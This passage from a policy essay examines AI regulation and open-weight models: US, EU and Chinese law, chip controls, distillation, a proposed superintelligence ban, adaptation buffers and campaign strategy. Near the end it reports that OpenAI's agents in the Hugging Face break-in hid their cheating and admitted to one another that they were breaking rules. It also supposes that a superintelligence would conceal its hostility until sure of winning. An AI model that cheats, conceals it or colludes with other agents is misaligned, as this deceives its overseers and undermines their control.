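Anthropic's lobbying has also raised doubts about how strict the company wants the tests to be. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reported in October on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it was under existing law.

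### The law in America, Europe and China

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals, but three states had laws in force or on the way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
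|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Presidential order on frontier models | Signed around the start of June 2026 | Voluntary federal reviews of new models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version public by 4 December | Independent evaluators, but no binding federal safety standards |
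| MONITOR Act | Public by 4 December | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies and binding standards |

The last three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Mollenkamp reported that an earlier House draft, released days after the presidential order, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft that would also override state laws. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

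A law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power may miss an open model as dangerous as the closed one it copies, because companies that catch up tend to need less computing power than the leader did. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that, and that even GPT-5 may have fallen short.

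Rules can also wrongly assume that one company makes a product and controls what happens to it afterwards. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how open-source developers in California found such assumptions in recent bills and persuaded lawmakers to change them without giving up the safety aims. But this takes technical and legal expertise, and many open-source projects have no lawyers or lobbyists.

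The EU's approach comes closest to treating open and closed models alike. As Özcan and colleagues described it in July 2025, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act recommends that developers of all general-purpose models take core safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor a model once its weights are public, the code's recommendations for open models focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. The French company Mistral had reportedly signed up.

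China's 2023 rules for generative AI also covered both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

Z.ai's two-week delay in August 2026 shows that a Chinese developer can delay a model because of its hacking ability, but not that Beijing would require a delay. Amodei says testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because they threaten China too. If China refused, an American regulator could block Reflection's next model and order websites in the United States to stop hosting Moonshot's, but people could still download Moonshot's files elsewhere.

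### Chips and distillation

Amodei's other two measures aim to limit who can train strong models. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, and he wants action against industrial-scale distillation. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for repression or permanent military superiority. He writes that this fear doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese army has.

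Chip controls can't stop anyone from running GLM-5.3, which fits on eight chips, but they could delay its successors. Distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so Amodei thinks it lets Chinese companies partly evade the controls and get within a few months of the American frontier. If chip controls and limits on distillation both worked, the capability lag would grow.

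Three extra months would help some defenders more than others. In the earlier example of repair times, the middle estimate of the lag was 150 days. The hospital, which needed 285 days to find, fix and install a repair, would still be 45 days late with the extra time. The company that needed 135 days would have 105 days to spare, up from 15.

The measures may not work that well. China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, yet its best open models are just months behind. Chips also reach China despite the restrictions. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted there through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report. A company can also get around limits on distillation by using a published model such as Kimi K3.1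 Pro as the teacher, without needing anyone's permission, though this would only help it reach the level of the open models, not the closed frontier.

All three of Amodei's measures would also burden Anthropic's competitors, which is why critics such as David Sacks accuse the company of using safety to protect its business. The measures could still be good policy, but Anthropic shouldn't decide how strict they are.

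### A halt at the frontier

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, according to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. When the two announced the bill on 3 September, they had not released the full text, and it was unclear how much support the bill had, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

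Open models don't defeat the plan's central idea, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence that people could download. But the summary doesn't mention open weights, and parts of the plan wouldn't work on open-weight models. For example, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It could order Anthropic to remove them from Claude, but it couldn't remove them from the existing copies of GLM-5.3.

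The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a loose reading, that might cover models already on sale in late 2026, and open models of similar ability would follow within months. The agency is also supposed to oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, which is possible only while the developer holds every copy. So the ban has to take effect well before anyone publishes a model that meets the definition.

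A halt by the United States alone would also work only for a limited time. Chinese developers would no longer have new, stronger American models to distil, which might slow them down, but they could probably reach the level American models had attained when the halt began within a year. After that, they would have the most capable models unless China had also agreed to stop.

Congress has less drastic options. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Hashim thinks this would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. That act would only have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors. This wouldn't slow anyone down, but it could help officials recognize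 when a limit had become urgent.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why some of these limits last longer than others. She was responding to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

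Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. Training the best model takes more and more computing power, so only a few organisations can do it. But once somebody has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Suppose the first model that can help a novice make smallpox costs $1 billion to train, and that cost falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it is about $4 million. A government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

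She proposes instead treating the preparation window as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease, screen DNA orders and help power grid owners rework their security. She still supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that the buffer starts earlier.

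*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), had similarly argued that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and impedes good uses along with bad ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that denying access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one laboratory publishes its model, the policy fails everywhere, whereas a hospital with good backups stays protected even if the hospital next door has none.

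The difficulty is getting governments to act before open models catch up. Toner, writing around spring 2025, thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. She suggested DNA screening as one response. The last stage of the American screening rules takes effect around October 2027, roughly two and a half years after her essay, which is much longer than open models took to catch up.

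Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast or several new dangers arrive together. She also says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long adapted to bad actors using dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Toner therefore thinks export controls on chips might help limit who can train a frontier model, even though they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

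### Waiting for the first disaster

If governments prepare this slowly, campaigners have to choose what to push for. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks voters hate paying to prevent a disaster but will support almost anything after the first one. He cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. Because he thinks campaigning for early action uses up goodwill and usually fails, he would do it only when the first disaster would come too late to learn from.

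This rule justifies acting in advance against an AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its hostility until it was sure of winning, and research into controlling it could take years. Criminal hacking doesn't qualify, because governments would step in after the first serious damage.

The rule seems sound, but it depends on governments acting quickly enough after the warning. The Hugging Face break-in is a fair test of that. Sanders cited it when he announced the bill, and by December Congress had tougher proposals than ever. But none was law nearly five months after the attack, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. With a lag of four to seven months, open models could catch up with the frontier two to four times in those 18 months. A catastrophe would presumably produce faster laws, but they still couldn't recall the model that had caused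 it.

The break-in also complicates what Alexander says about takeover. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking the rules. So warning signs may appear while AI systems are still too weak to hide them well. But counting on this would be reckless, because a more capable system might hide them successfully.

Biology is the hardest case. Alexander expects a small attack to come first and frighten governments into acting, but nothing guarantees that the first attack will be small. COVID-19, one of his own examples, shows that the first event to get everyone's attention can kill tens of millions, although it wasn't an AI-assisted attack.

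Suppose that a serious AI-assisted biological attack is going to happen, and that there is a 1% chance that the first one kills 30 million people instead of a handful. Waiting for a warning then puts

0.01 × 30,000,000 = 300,000

lives at risk in expectation. If early limits on open models would halve that risk, they would be worth 150,000 lives. But a campaign for those limits might have only a 5% chance of success, which brings its value down to 7,500. A campaign for universal DNA screening that would prevent just as much, with a 50% chance of success, would be worth 75,000. All the inputs except the death toll are invented, but they show that Alexander's argument can justify staying out of a fight over open weights without justifying a wait for the first attack. Someone who accepts his political judgement still has a strong reason to push for screening, vaccines and disease monitoring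 now.

### Should safety advocates oppose open releases?

Alexander is neutral on open weights, although he doubts that they can last. He argues that the coalition behind them is strong and sincere, and that fighting it would use up all the safety movement's political capital and still fail. He would state his prediction honestly, take no action and save that capital for preventing AI takeover. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because the freedom they offer is valuable. Ryan Greenblatt also advises against campaigning for or against open weights, but because open models may reduce the risk of takeover. Some people go further and hope that open models will cause small, survivable disasters that alert everyone to the danger.

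Casper is much less willing to wait, and argues that anyone who takes AI safety seriously has to take the risks of open weights seriously. He points out that people who make sexual images of children already prefer open models because they can work offline, with almost no chance of being detected. Governments haven't banned open models in response, which counts against the theory that they overreact to the first real harm.

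In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Andrew Dickson objects that companies such as Anthropic rely on safeguards that others can train out of an open model. Someone can accept this and still agree with Alexander that a campaign against open releases would fail. But staying neutral on such a campaign doesn't justify a safety plan that works only if every dangerous model stays closed.

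Toner thinks the safety movement has also confused people about what it wants. In her experience, many who call for keeping AI away from terrorists are at least as worried about takeover, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. They also expect AI to progress so fast that the restrictions would be needed only briefly. Their listeners hear a demand for permanent controls on everyone's computers, which would be invasive and probably wouldn't work. She would rather they argued for what they mean, such as a delay of a year or two before new abilities become freely available.

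Alexander is similarly happy to support good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters admit that they do. For the MONITOR Act, that would mean telling Reflection and its customers plainly that the government might forbid the company from publishing its next model.
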